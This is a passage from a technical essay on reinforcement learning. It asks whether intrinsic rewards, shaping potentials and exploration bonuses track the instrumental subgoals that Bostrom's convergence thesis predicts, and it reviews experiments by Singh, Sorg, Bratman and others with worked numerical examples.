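The best reward also produced a better routine. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so an agent does best by going back and forth between the two. Agents with the best reward did this, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Agents with some other candidate rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

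The negative values in the fitness-based reward also help the agent learn, by making it explore. Its estimates start near zero, so a small penalty for hunger on every step makes untried actions look better than those it has tried. A fitness-based reward that gave a positive value for eating and zero otherwise did far worse. So in this experiment, even the fitness-based reward owed much of its success to how it steered learning.

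The six environments in the experiment were versions of a single one, with the same rule about food in boxes, and the experimenters had included the state of the boxes among the things a reward could depend on. The result shows that a search over rewards will find a shared means when one exists, but it cannot show how often unrelated environments share their means, which is the larger part of Bostrom's claim.

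### A matter of degree

Singh and colleagues concluded from these experiments that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded thing leads to evolutionary success. Sex is closer to reproduction than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of reproductive success, and natural selection can attach a reward to either. Strictly, even food belongs on this scale. In the experiments, the same search, using the same test, produced the rewards for eating and for opening a box.

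This conclusion does not contradict the separation view. An opened box is still an end for the learner, even though the search that chose the reward function included a reward for it only as a means to more meals.

Singh and colleagues also warned against equating intrinsic reward with a learned value function. Psychologists distinguish primary rewards, which work without any learning, from secondary rewards, which work because the animal has learned that they predict a primary one. A value function corresponds to secondary reward. In the 1940s and 1950s, Clark Hull's influential theory of motivation implied that curiosity must be secondary too, learned because exploring has led to food.

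The evidence went against the idea that exploration is rewarding only because animals learn that it leads to other rewards. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to other rewards. A secondary reward also fades unless the animal keeps getting the primary reward it predicts, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps its appeal. Singh and colleagues therefore count intrinsic rewards as primary, built in from the start of life.

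An instrumental subgoal behaves like a secondary reward in this respect. When the planner learns that the box is unlocked, it no longer values the key. So if subgoals and intrinsic rewards have a common source, they reach the agent by different routes. The agent derives subgoals from what it knows about its environment, while intrinsic rewards come from a selection process that tested rewards on earlier agents or in other environments.

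### Rewards that fit the learner

In another experiment in the same paper, the best reward depended on the learner's faults as well as on the world, which complicates the idea of a common source. A simulated bird lived in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when standing on the same square. It learned a model of its environment and used it to plan at every step, but the model represented the bird's situation only by what the bird could see at that moment. The model therefore kept predicting food in places where the bird had found food before.

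A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently, and with it the bird ate about 409.

Searching places one hasn't visited lately is a sensible way to look for worms, and a planner that remembered where it had been would do so without any bonus. The bonus helped as much as it did because the agent's model could not remember. Singh and colleagues called compensating for an agent's limits a major function of intrinsic rewards. They also quoted an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent that fully understood the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants, but one without that understanding benefits from caring about intermediate things such as eating.

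A more recent simulation used no fitness function. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let agents move about a flat world, eat, lose energy, have offspring and die. Agents with more energy lived longer and reproduced more. Each newborn inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes, but had to learn its behavior from scratch. The reward function had two adjustable weights, one for food eaten and one for the force of the agent's movements. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each.

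The weight for food was positive in almost every agent, as the common-source view would predict. The weight for movement varied between runs. Moving burns energy, and the weight evolved to be slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya guessed that a positive weight helps newborns that have not yet found any food by getting them moving. When the food supply shifted from corner to corner, the weight for movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

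Unexpectedly, the evolved reward for food stayed small in a smaller world with the same food supply, where agents ate more than four times as much per step. Food was just as necessary there, and a planner would still have gone to get it, but agents bumped into enough of it that a strong reward made little difference. An evolved reward therefore reflects how much the reward helps the learner, which can be small even when the thing itself is essential. A list of useful means inferred from an evolved reward function would miss some, and might add others, such as vigorous movement.

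### The value function as the ideal potential

The case for a common source is stronger for potential-based shaping. Any potential leaves the best policies unchanged, so a designer can choose the one that helps most, which is the value function of the best policy, written V*.

To see why, recall that Q(s, a) is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, E[ R + γV*(s′) ], and that V*(s) is the highest Q among the actions available in s. If the designer uses V* as the potential, the average shaped reward for a single action is

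E[ R + γV*(s′) − V*(s) ] = Q(s, a) − V*(s)

When the shaping potential is the optimal value function, the expected shaped reward is zero for a best action and negative for every other action. An agent that maximizes only its next expected reward will therefore act as well as one that plans to the end. As Klassen points out in the course slides, the optimal value of every state in the shaped problem is then zero.

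In the key room, where the discount is 0.9, V* at the start is 0.9 if the box is locked and 1 if it is unlocked. Once the agent holds the key, V* is 1 in either case. When the box is open, the attempt is over and V* is 0.

| Situation | Action | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, no key | Fetch the key | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Locked, no key | Try the box | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 |
| Locked, holding the key | Open the box | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
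| Locked, holding the key | Drop the key | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |
| Unlocked, no key | Fetch the key | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Unlocked, no key | Open the box | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

The shaped reward for fetching the key is zero when the agent needs the key and −0.1 when it doesn't, whereas a flat bonus would be the same in both rooms. The perfect shaping term contains the planner's whole ranking of means, including how much the agent loses by choosing a worse one.

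The same holds for information, if the state includes what the agent knows. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the box is locked, and its best plan, trying the box first, is worth 0.905. It could instead spend one action looking at the lock, which raises that value to 0.95 on average, or checking the box's colour, which leaves it at 0.905. With V* as the potential, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.905 = −0.05 for looking at the lock and 0.9 × 0.905 − 0.905, or about −0.09, for checking the colour. For trying the box, it is 0 on average. A typical curiosity bonus could reward both kinds of looking, but the ideal shaping term penalizes both, and penalizes the useless one more.

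An equivalence from planning research shows how close the two things are. Planners that cannot search to the end of a problem often look a fixed number of steps ahead and add an estimate of how good the final position is, as Claude Shannon suggested for chess programs in 1950. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compared this with potential-based shaping. Over H steps, the shaping terms cancel until only two are left:

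shaped total = task reward over H steps + γᴴΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

Every plan starts from the same state, so shaping ranks plans exactly as the estimate at the end of the search would. When that estimate is V* and the planner computes its averages exactly, a short search chooses as well as a full one. The ideal potential is therefore the same quantity that a planner uses in place of searching further.

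Learners benefit by getting feedback sooner. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, defined the reward horizon as, roughly, the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first one. They proved that the experience a simple learning algorithm needs grows exponentially with this horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. In a deterministic environment with four actions per step, a horizon of five leaves 4⁵ = 1,024 action sequences to compare at each decision. With V* as the shaping potential, the horizon is one, which leaves four.

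Anyone who knows V* has already solved the task, so a designer can only approximate it. The approximation includes the designer's guesses about which means are useful. Learning will correct a wrong guess, given enough time.

The rewards for opened boxes, by contrast, did not cancel out, and an agent could collect them indefinitely. Singh and colleagues argued that an ordinary shaping reward would have been of little use in the step condition because its effect might have worn off before the food came. Sorg and colleagues proved that if two routes have the same length, start and end, and earn the same task reward, no potential-based reward can make an agent prefer one to the other, but a general reward function can. Potential-based shaping is therefore the part of reward design that matches a planner's values most exactly, but it has the least power to change behaviour permanently.

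### From one goal to many

V* is defined for a single task, but averaging it over tasks can connect it to instrumental convergence, which concerns many tasks. This step is a reconstruction that neither Sorg nor Klassen proposed.

Return to the room with ten boxes, where one key opens eight of them and the other two are unlocked. Ten agents each want a different box. Suppose the designer must give all ten the same potential and uses the average of their value functions. At the start, V* is 0.9 for the eight agents with locked boxes and 1 for the other two, which averages 0.92. Holding the key is worth 1 to all ten. With this potential, an agent that looks only one step ahead gets these shaped rewards at the start:

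- Fetching the key earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.92 = −0.02, whichever box the agent wants.
- Trying its own box, if locked, earns 0.9 × 0.92 − 0.92, or about −0.09.
- Opening its own box, if unlocked, earns 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

The eight agents that need the key fetch it, and the other two go straight to their boxes. The same potential guides all ten correctly, though it contains no information about any particular agent's goal.

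The averaged potential doesn't always work so well. If the two unlocked boxes are one step further away, their owners must walk before they can open them. Those two agents then get no immediate reward for ignoring the key, and if they look only one step ahead, the averaged potential leads them to fetch it. An observer who used Bostrom's thesis to predict that everyone in the room would start with the key would be wrong about the same two agents, because the observer, like the designer, relied on what helps most goals.

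Turner's measure of power is an average of this sort. It averages the best future reward available from a state over many possible reward functions, with some rescaling. A designer who rewards agents for reaching states that are valuable for many tasks is therefore approximating the quantity Turner used to formalize instrumental convergence. This is the strongest form of the common-source view. It holds only if the designer's tasks resemble the goals that the thesis is about and the bonus tracks the average value itself, not just something correlated with it.

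### Does an ideal planner maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argued for a more ambitious link that needs no averaging over goals. They claimed that an ideal planner also maximises empowerment. If so, this standard intrinsic reward would follow from ideal planning.

Hayashi and Takahashi's ideal planner is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer could run. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its prior plausibility and the evidence so far, and plans over all possible sequences of actions. Self-AIXI is a version that learns to predict its own future actions instead of searching every sequence. It makes these predictions with a weighted mixture of policies, which it improves with experience.

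1. Empowerment is the number of bits that an outcome reveals about which actions the agent took, for the choice of actions that makes this number largest. It is hard to compute, so researchers estimate it with a second model that guesses the actions from the outcome. The estimate equals the true figure minus a gap, which measures how far the guesses differ from the correct probabilities. (The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and positive otherwise.)
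2. Hayashi and Takahashi identify the correct probabilities with the optimal policy, and the guesses with Self-AIXI's mixture of policies.
3. The gap in the empowerment estimate then becomes the difference between the mixture and the optimal policy. Self-AIXI's objective, in their version, already includes a penalty for this difference.
4. As Self-AIXI learns, its performance approaches AIXI's. Hayashi and Takahashi take this to mean that the gap shrinks to zero, which maximises the estimate. They conclude that AIXI is an empowerment maximiser.

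The trouble lies in what "maximises" refers to. In their formula,

estimated empowerment = true empowerment − gap

the maximum is over the guesses, with the agent's situation held fixed. Closing the gap makes the estimate equal to the true figure, whatever that is. It gives the agent no reason to go where the true figure is high.

Suppose an agent can stand in a hall, where four moves lead to four different places, or enter a cell it can never leave, where every action has the same result. Its one-step empowerment is 2 bits in the hall and 0 in the cell. The task reward is 1 per step in the cell and nothing in the hall. With a discount of 0.9, staying in the cell forever gives a discounted return of 10, so an ideal planner enters it. Once the planner has learned everything, the gap between its true and estimated empowerment is zero, so its estimate is 0 bits. A beginner still in the hall,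 with a gap of 1.5 bits, would have an estimate of 0.5 bits, and so would be more empowered than the planner by this measure.

Another problem is that performance can converge without the policies converging. If two routes are equally good, the optimal policy may always take the left one while the learner always takes the right. Their rewards are then equal, but the gap between their policies has not shrunk. Hayashi and Takahashi also tie the distribution over actions to the optimal policy, whereas empowerment uses whichever distribution makes the outcome reveal the most about the agent's choice. If the optimal policy always takes the same action in a given situation, the outcome reveals nothing new about that choice, and the result is 0 bits even in the hall.

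The paper's appendix explains that the extra term changes how the agent learns but not the optimal policy, and that the term vanishes once the mixture matches that policy. In this respect the term resembles potential-based shaping. Yet according to the paper's conclusion, an empowerment-seeking agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward will prefer the one with more control. A penalty for departing from the optimal policy cannot produce that preference. If the optimal policy favours the region with more control because of later rewards, an ordinary planner favours it too, and if the optimal policy favours neither region, the penalty doesn't either.

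One claim in the paper survives these objections: maximising reward often requires an agent to reach states where it has more control. But this is the instrumental convergence thesis, and the equations about the gap do not support it. The evidence has to come from results about many reward functions, such as Turner's. For a randomly chosen goal, the hall will often be the better place to stand because it leaves more outcomes within reach. The agent whose reward is in the cell is an exception, even though it plans perfectly.

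## The view that bonuses replace planning the agent cannot do

A planner that can work out every consequence of its actions does not need a bonus, because it already explores a corridor or fetches a key exactly when doing so serves its goal. Real agents look only a few steps ahead, forget where they have been, or rely on a faulty model of their surroundings, and a bonus can push them towards something that better planning would have found. On this view, the success of a bonus is mainly evidence about the agent's limits, and only secondarily about what is useful in the world.

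The idea comes from Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010). In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, they asked when a designer does better by giving an agent a goal that differs from the designer's own. Their research grew out of the search for optimal rewards, and the forgetful bird in the previous section was one of their examples. They did not discuss Omohundro or Bostrom, so applying their argument to instrumental subgoals is a reconstruction.

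### Six agents

Sorg and colleagues described an agent by the reward it maximises and by its settings, such as how far ahead it plans or how fast it learns. The designer can give the agent the task reward, or search for a different internal reward that leads the agent to earn more task reward in the end. The designer can also keep some customary settings, find the best settings that the available computing power allows, or imagine the best settings with no limit at all. This makes six agents:

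| Reward the agent maximises | Customary settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

Part of the ranking follows from the definitions. A designer with more options can still choose the old ones, so B does at least as well as A, E does at least as well as B, and no agent does better than F. The definitions don't settle whether E does strictly better than B. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that it does in many environments. If so, a well-chosen reward recovers some of the performance lost to the agent's limits.

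They also conjectured that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate internal reward. The paper states this as E and F performing equally well, but the reason it gives, that an unbounded agent can already maximise the task reward perfectly, is a reason for C and F to be equal. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) restated the conjecture in that sense, as the claim that choosing a better reward helps only limited agents.

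In this sense the conjecture is nearly true by definition. Sorg and colleagues allow an unbounded agent to follow any rule that turns its past observations into actions, so some unbounded agent with the plain task reward can do whatever F does. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly the benefit of a separate reward shrinks as the limits loosen, and how capable an agent must be before it counts as unbounded in a given environment.

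Even if the conjecture is true, an unbounded agent would still pursue the things a bonus rewards, as instrumental subgoals, wherever they served its goal.

### A bird that cannot look far enough ahead

The first experiment used the forgetful bird's grid of three corridors, but here the bird could see the worm from anywhere. It learned from experience what its moves did, and before each move it planned a fixed number of steps ahead, between 0 and 9. From the worst position, it had to look 8 steps ahead to find a plan that ended with eating the worm.

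Consider a bird that looks four steps ahead when the worm is seven steps away. Every plan it can examine earns nothing, so it picks a move at random and wanders about. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for doing things the bird had not done lately. For taking an action in a given place, the bird received a multiple of

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since it last took that action there. Repeating an action at once earns nothing, repeating it after 2 steps earns half the maximum, and repeating it after 20 steps earns 95% of it. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights on food and on recency, then measured how much the bird ate over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

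At depth 0 the bird did not plan at all, so it moved at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 and above, the task reward alone produced the best possible behaviour. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, and at some of them a bird with the bonus ate as much as a bird without it that planned two or more steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues suggested that limits other than planning depth would show the same pattern, with the largest benefit at some intermediate level of ability.

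This is the clearest evidence for the view, because the worms and corridors stayed the same while the agent changed, and the benefit of the bonus went from nothing to a lot and back to nothing. The bonus kept the bird moving to new places until the worm was within its planning range. An observer could easily mistake this for curiosity, but the bird could see the worm the whole time and had nothing to learn about its location.

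A planner counts as "unbounded" here if it looks far enough ahead for its environment. A planner that looks 8 steps ahead is unbounded in a 3 × 3 grid but badly limited in chess, so the same agent can need a bonus in one environment and not in another.

### Hidden worms, a dark room and a fan

In three further foraging experiments, the bird had unlimited planning depth but a poor understanding of its surroundings. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per step in each experiment. The last row gives the result for the strongest comparison agent that Sorg and colleagues reported in each environment.

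| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Task reward alone | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Comparison agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The hidden-worm experiment repeats the forgetful-bird experiment with lives of 200,000 steps instead of 10,000. The comparison agent had no recency bonus, but it kept track of which corridors it had checked since its last meal and used this in planning. It ate about 50% more than the bird with the bonus.

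The bird's memory never improved, so it needed the bonus for life. This qualifies the advice in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that exploration bonuses should fade. Fading makes sense if the agent's only problem is that it has not learned the environment yet. Sorg and colleagues noted that most theory about bonuses deals with that case, whereas in their foraging tasks the best behaviour was to keep exploring forever.

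In the dark-room experiment, the quickest route between the two places where worms appeared passed through a room two squares long. The bird could not tell the two squares apart. Its model assumed that its next location depended only on what it could sense now, so it expected that stepping out of the room would sometimes take it to the far side. With the task reward alone, it kept entering the room and leaving on the side where it had entered.

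Sorg and colleagues let the reward depend on how wrong the bird's model had recently been in each place. They used a running average so that errors due to chance would cancel out. Moves in this environment fail 10% of the time, so a correct model gives success a probability of 0.9. Its error is +0.1 when a move succeeds and −0.9 when it fails, which averages to zero. Inside the dark room, the errors do not cancel, because the model is wrong.

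The best reward had a weight of 0.267 on food and −0.963 on model error, so the bird learned to take the long way round. It did almost as well as the best agent that always avoided the room. Sorg and colleagues did not report how an agent that could keep track of its position in the dark would have done. A typical curiosity bonus rewards model error rather than penalizing it. The best reward did include a little curiosity, with a weight of 0.047 on actions the bird had seldom tried, because a bird that avoided everything it could not predict would never build a model. That part of the reward shrank as the bird gained experience.

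If a predictor is always wrong about some place, there may be something to learn there, or there may be something this agent will never learn. Whether the best bonus is positive or negative depends on which is true, and that depends partly on the agent. If its model could represent its position in the dark room, the room would be a useful short cut.

The last of the three experiments replaced the dark room with a fan that blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model could not represent this either, because it assumed the worm's location did not affect the bird's movements. Rewarded only for food, the bird kept trying to push past the fan. The best reward was almost the same as in the dark room. When Sorg and colleagues swapped the two rewards, the dark-room reward earned 0.0782 with the fan, and the fan reward earned 0.0896 in the dark room. A reward that compensates for a weakness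 in the agent can therefore carry over to another environment where the same weakness matters, although both environments here were small foraging grids.

Sorg and colleagues also tested a standard task in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip passes a certain height. The agent was a Q-learner that approximated its value estimates at an adjustable resolution. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest, where the estimates were too crude for the agent to use it.

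### A reward that cancels the model's mistake

In a companion paper, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proved that a good reward can make up for an arbitrarily bad model. Let C(s, a) be any score that the designer wants the agent to give to action a in state s. The designer sets the reward to

R(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ E[ max C(s′, a′) ]

where the average E is over the next states that the agent's own model predicts, right or wrong. When the agent plans with this reward, it adds the discounted future back in, using the same model, and arrives at C. The errors in the model cancel. If the model is correct and C is the true Q, the formula gives back the plain task reward.

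In the locked-box room, the discount is 0.9, fetching the key is worth 0.9, and holding it is worth 1. Suppose the agent's model wrongly predicts that the key will slip out of its hand and leave it where it started. The agent then expects never to open the box, so the task reward alone gives it no reason to try for the key. The formula gives fetching the key a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 if the agent's model is correct, but 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09 with this faulty model. That is enough to make the agent reach for the key. It then finds that it is holding the key and opens the box.

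The key is equally useful to both agents, but only the one with the bad model needs a bonus for it, and the size of that bonus measures the model's error. The reward functions that work best therefore reflect both the environment and the agent's errors, and someone who tried to infer from them which things are useful could not easily separate the two.

Using the theorem to design rewards has the same drawback as using the optimal value function as a potential, because the designer would already need to know the right scores.

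### Exploring without a bonus

An unbounded agent does not need a reward for exploring, because what it learns will help it earn more later. Researchers make this precise by including the agent's beliefs in its state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the state might be "in front of two machines". In the enlarged problem, it is "in front of two machines, and the second has a 50% chance of being good". Trying a machine changes the state because it changes the belief. An agent that starts from its initial beliefs, updates them correctly and maximises its expected reward in the enlarged problem is Bayes-optimal. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains that such an agent considers both how much reward an action yields and how much it will learn from the action, because it can use what it learns to earn more.

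Suppose there are two machines and the discount factor is 0.9. The first always gives a reward of 0.6. The second either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent assigns these equal probability. An agent that maximizes only its next reward never tries the second machine, because that machine's expected reward is 0.5.

The Bayes-optimal agent works backwards from what it might come to know. If it knew that the second machine pays 1, it would use it for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it knew that the second machine pays 0, it would use the first, worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Trying the second machine now is therefore worth

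0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 7.7

and never trying it is worth 6. The agent gives up 0.1 on the first step and expects to gain 1.8 from what it learns. It would have done better still if it had known the answer from the start, which would be worth 8 on average. The 0.3 difference is the price of finding out.

The agent's willingness to explore depends on how much it expects to use what it learns. With a general discount factor γ, trying the second machine is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/3, so a less patient agent with the same beliefs does not explore. A Bayes-optimal agent would not try a third machine that pays either 0.4 or 0.5, since the first machine is better in either case. This is Bostrom's point about information that changes no decision.

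If the short-sighted agent gets a bonus of 0.2 the first time it tries any machine whose payment it doesn't know, it values the second machine at 0.7, the third at 0.65 and the first at 0.6. It therefore starts with the second machine, as the Bayes-optimal agent does. If that machine pays 1, the agent stays with it. If it pays 0, the agent tries the third machine, losing 0.15 to learn something it cannot use, and then settles on the first. The bonus replaces the missing foresight quite well, but it is the same size whether or not the information is useful.

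Sorg and colleagues pointed to a general result behind the example, which Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved in 2009. A reward for rarely tried actions, shrinking in inverse proportion to the number of tries, lets an agent catch up with a Bayes-optimal one in polynomial time.

Building a Bayes-optimal agent is usually impractical because the number of possible beliefs is far too large. If a building has 30 doors, and the agent may know each to be open, know it to be locked, or not know, there are 3³⁰ states of knowledge, about 206 trillion, not counting the agent's location. In *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lopes and Montesano (2014) describe the general problem of choosing the best way to explore as intractable. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a planner that samples many possible worlds consistent with its beliefs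 and tries out plans in each. It provably approaches Bayes-optimal behaviour as the number of samples grows without limit. With any finite number it falls short, and a bonus might help make up the difference.

Bayes-optimal behaviour also depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that is wrongly certain that the second machine pays 0 will never try it, however well it plans.

### Planning more or learning a better reward

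Finding a good internal reward takes a lot of computing, which the 2010 experiments left out of the comparison. The agent might have done just as well with the plain task reward if it had spent the same computing time planning further ahead. Bratman and colleagues tested this by counting all the computing time, including the time spent finding the reward. They split the agent into an actor, which plans its moves to maximise whatever reward it currently has, and a critic, which keeps choosing rewards for the actor and learns from the task reward which choices turn out well.

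In a foraging grid much like the corridors, Bratman and colleagues compared actors that planned between 3 and 11 steps ahead. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds of computing per decision, agents did better if they planned less deeply and spent the remaining time learning a reward. Above that, a conventional agent that spent all its time planning for the task reward did better, and at depth 11 it behaved optimally.

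Other tests used UCT, a planner that samples possible futures instead of checking them all. Learning a reward was worthwhile only when the planner had less than about 8 milliseconds per decision in a larger grid, or less than about 2 milliseconds in a version with dark rooms. These figures depend on the computers of 2012, but the pattern fits Sorg and colleagues' conjecture, since the benefit disappears once the planner has enough time to do the planning itself.

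There were two exceptions. When the UCT agents had to learn their own model, the ones with a critic did better at every time limit that Bratman and colleagues tried. This was partly because the critic's rewards kept the actor exploring, which gave it a better model, and extra planning time does not make up for missing data. In the board game Othello, agents with a critic took up to nearly twice as long per move at the same search settings, but they still did better than conventional agents given the same time per move.

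In a taxi task, the agent had to collect a passenger and deliver them to one of four places. The critic could choose from 36 rewards for the actor, including one for being at each of 25 locations and one for each place the passenger could be. A critic that looked for a single fixed reward did poorly, because no single reward helped much. A critic that chose rewards according to the situation did much better than the conventional agents when time was short. Bratman and colleagues described this critic as in effect choosing subgoals that the actor could reach with far less computation.

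Such a reward is an instrumental subgoal for the critic and an intrinsic reward for the actor. The critic rewards reaching a location only because doing so leads to deliveries, and changes the reward as soon as something else would help more. The actor maximises whatever reward it has. A single agent that split its work this way would contain both things that the separation view keeps apart.

Later work kept the principle that the right reward depends on the learner. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a method for a teacher to adjust the reward to the learner's current policy. In one test, a learner on a line had to pick up a key before it could collect the goal reward. The method produced different rewards for learners with different starting policies, although the key and the goal were the same.

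### Exploration bonuses in Atari games

The experiments so far used small worlds in which researchers could calculate the best behaviour. The view predicts that in larger environments, bonuses will matter less as learners improve. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), a study of Atari games, fits this prediction. It used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, to compare several exploration bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best and occasionally a random one.

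The bonuses brought large gains on Montezuma's Revenge, the game most researchers had used to tune them. Three of them, including RND, reached about 5,000 points, while the ε-greedy agent did poorly. On six other games classed as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, and on one of these, Gravitar, ε-greedy did clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt by about the same amount on others. Ali Taïga and colleagues got similar results after tuning the bonuses on different games, and training for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not change the results on the hard games.

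They explain that researchers had listed the six games as hard to explore because an earlier learner, DQN, could not get a high score on them with ε-greedy exploration. A stronger learner could, so the label partly reflected DQN's limitations. But Rainbow still needed a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, so a better learning algorithm alone did not remove every need for exploration.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* reports the same pattern for agents with different kinds of memory. Adding a bonus improved the performance of agents that were stuck and had almost no effect on those already succeeding.

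### Training agents to explore

A Bayes-optimal agent explores because it expects to use what it learns. Some recent work tries to train agents to do the same without a bonus, usually by meta-reinforcement learning. The agent trains on many related tasks and has several attempts at each, so it can use what it learns in one attempt to do better in the next. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that efficient exploration must target whatever differs between the tasks, such as where the cutlery is in each kitchen. The agent can learn once and for all whatever is the same in every kitchen.

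Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to choose between three slot machines with unknown odds of paying. The machines changed every 30 rounds on average. The model's only reward was what the machines paid. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a player who knows the odds, it scored 0.704. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks machines according to how likely they are to be best, scored 0.614, and ε-greedy scored 0.499.

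Rentschler and Roberts then removed the conditions that make exploring worthwhile. When the machines changed after every round, so that nothing the model learned was useful later, its score fell to 0.043. When they cut its memory from 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) to 32, the score fell to −0.052. They found a similar drop in a grid where the agent had to find a goal without falling into holes. The score was 0.670 when the grid lasted for 30 attempts on average, and −0.050 when it changed after every attempt. These results are what one would expect from an agent that explores as a means to an end.

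A third test complicates that reading. Rentschler and Roberts trained the model to maximize only its reward in the current round, which should remove any reason to learn for the future. It still explored in the slot-machine task, with little loss of performance. They suggested that the model's estimates vary in a way that resembles random draws from its beliefs, so it sometimes tries a machine because its estimate for that machine happens to be high. Exploration of this kind is not an instrumental subgoal. But in the grid, where the agent has to take a series of steps before it learns anything, the score fell to 0.408 when the model was not trained to value future attempts.

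The training data also reduced the need for a bonus. Rentschler and Roberts generated it with random actions, which are enough to find rewards in small tasks but would seldom find any in a task that needs ten correct moves in a row.

The same approach works with language agents in richer tasks. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes LaMer, which trains agents to maximise reward over several attempts and lets them reflect on each attempt before the next. LaMer improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% on MineSweeper and 19% on Webshop, a simulated shopping site.

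Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, changed the objective instead of the tasks. Their method scores a policy by the best result it would get in several tries, given the agent's uncertainty about the value of each action. Suppose exactly one of two machines pays 1, and the agent thinks there is a 75% chance that it is the first. With one try, the agent should always choose the first machine. With two tries, counting only the better result, always choosing the first still wins 75% of the time. Choosing the first machine with a probability of 0.75 on each try raises this to about 81%, so the best policy now sometimes chooses the second machine.

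They tested the method on Craftax, a large survival and exploration game. A standard learning algorithm scored 9.31% of the maximum reward. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, raised this to between 11.66% and 11.85%, depending on the version. The new method scored 11.87% with no bonus, about the same as a well-tuned entropy bonus. The novelty bonus RND, used without the entropy bonus, scored only 9.62%.

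Whether this counts as exploring without a bonus depends on the definition of a bonus. Nishimori and colleagues add nothing to the reward, but their agent maximises its best result over several tries instead of its average result, which is a different goal. They also found that its behaviour looked more like extra randomness than a deliberate search for information. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies starting with high estimates for untried actions as a form of bonus, even though this does not change the reward either.

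Another approach still measures novelty but doesn't use it as a reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that training an agent to seek novelty is wasteful, because the reward keeps changing as things stop being new and the agent has to keep relearning what to do. It instead explores with a tree search guided directly by uncertainty estimates, so the agent is never trained to seek novelty.

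Agents trained without bonuses still have trouble when they never see a reward during training. In one task in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, the agent could fall while looking for the goal. Without a bonus, it learned to avoid falling by staying where it was safe until time ran out, so it never reached the goal. With a bonus, it fell more often but learned the task. The agent without the bonus never collected the data it needed to begin learning the task, and planning with what it knew could not have supplied that data. A Bayes-optimal agent that thought there might be a goal beyond the safe area would have accepted some falls to find out.

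## Whether curiosity and control bonuses reward what planners would seek

A bonus can substitute for missing planning only if it rewards roughly what better planning would have chosen. Bostrom's five categories are too loose to test this, because curiosity sounds like cognitive enhancement and control sounds like resource acquisition regardless of how the bonuses are calculated. A fair test needs a numerical measure of how useful a state is to agents with many different goals.

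### Usefulness across many goals

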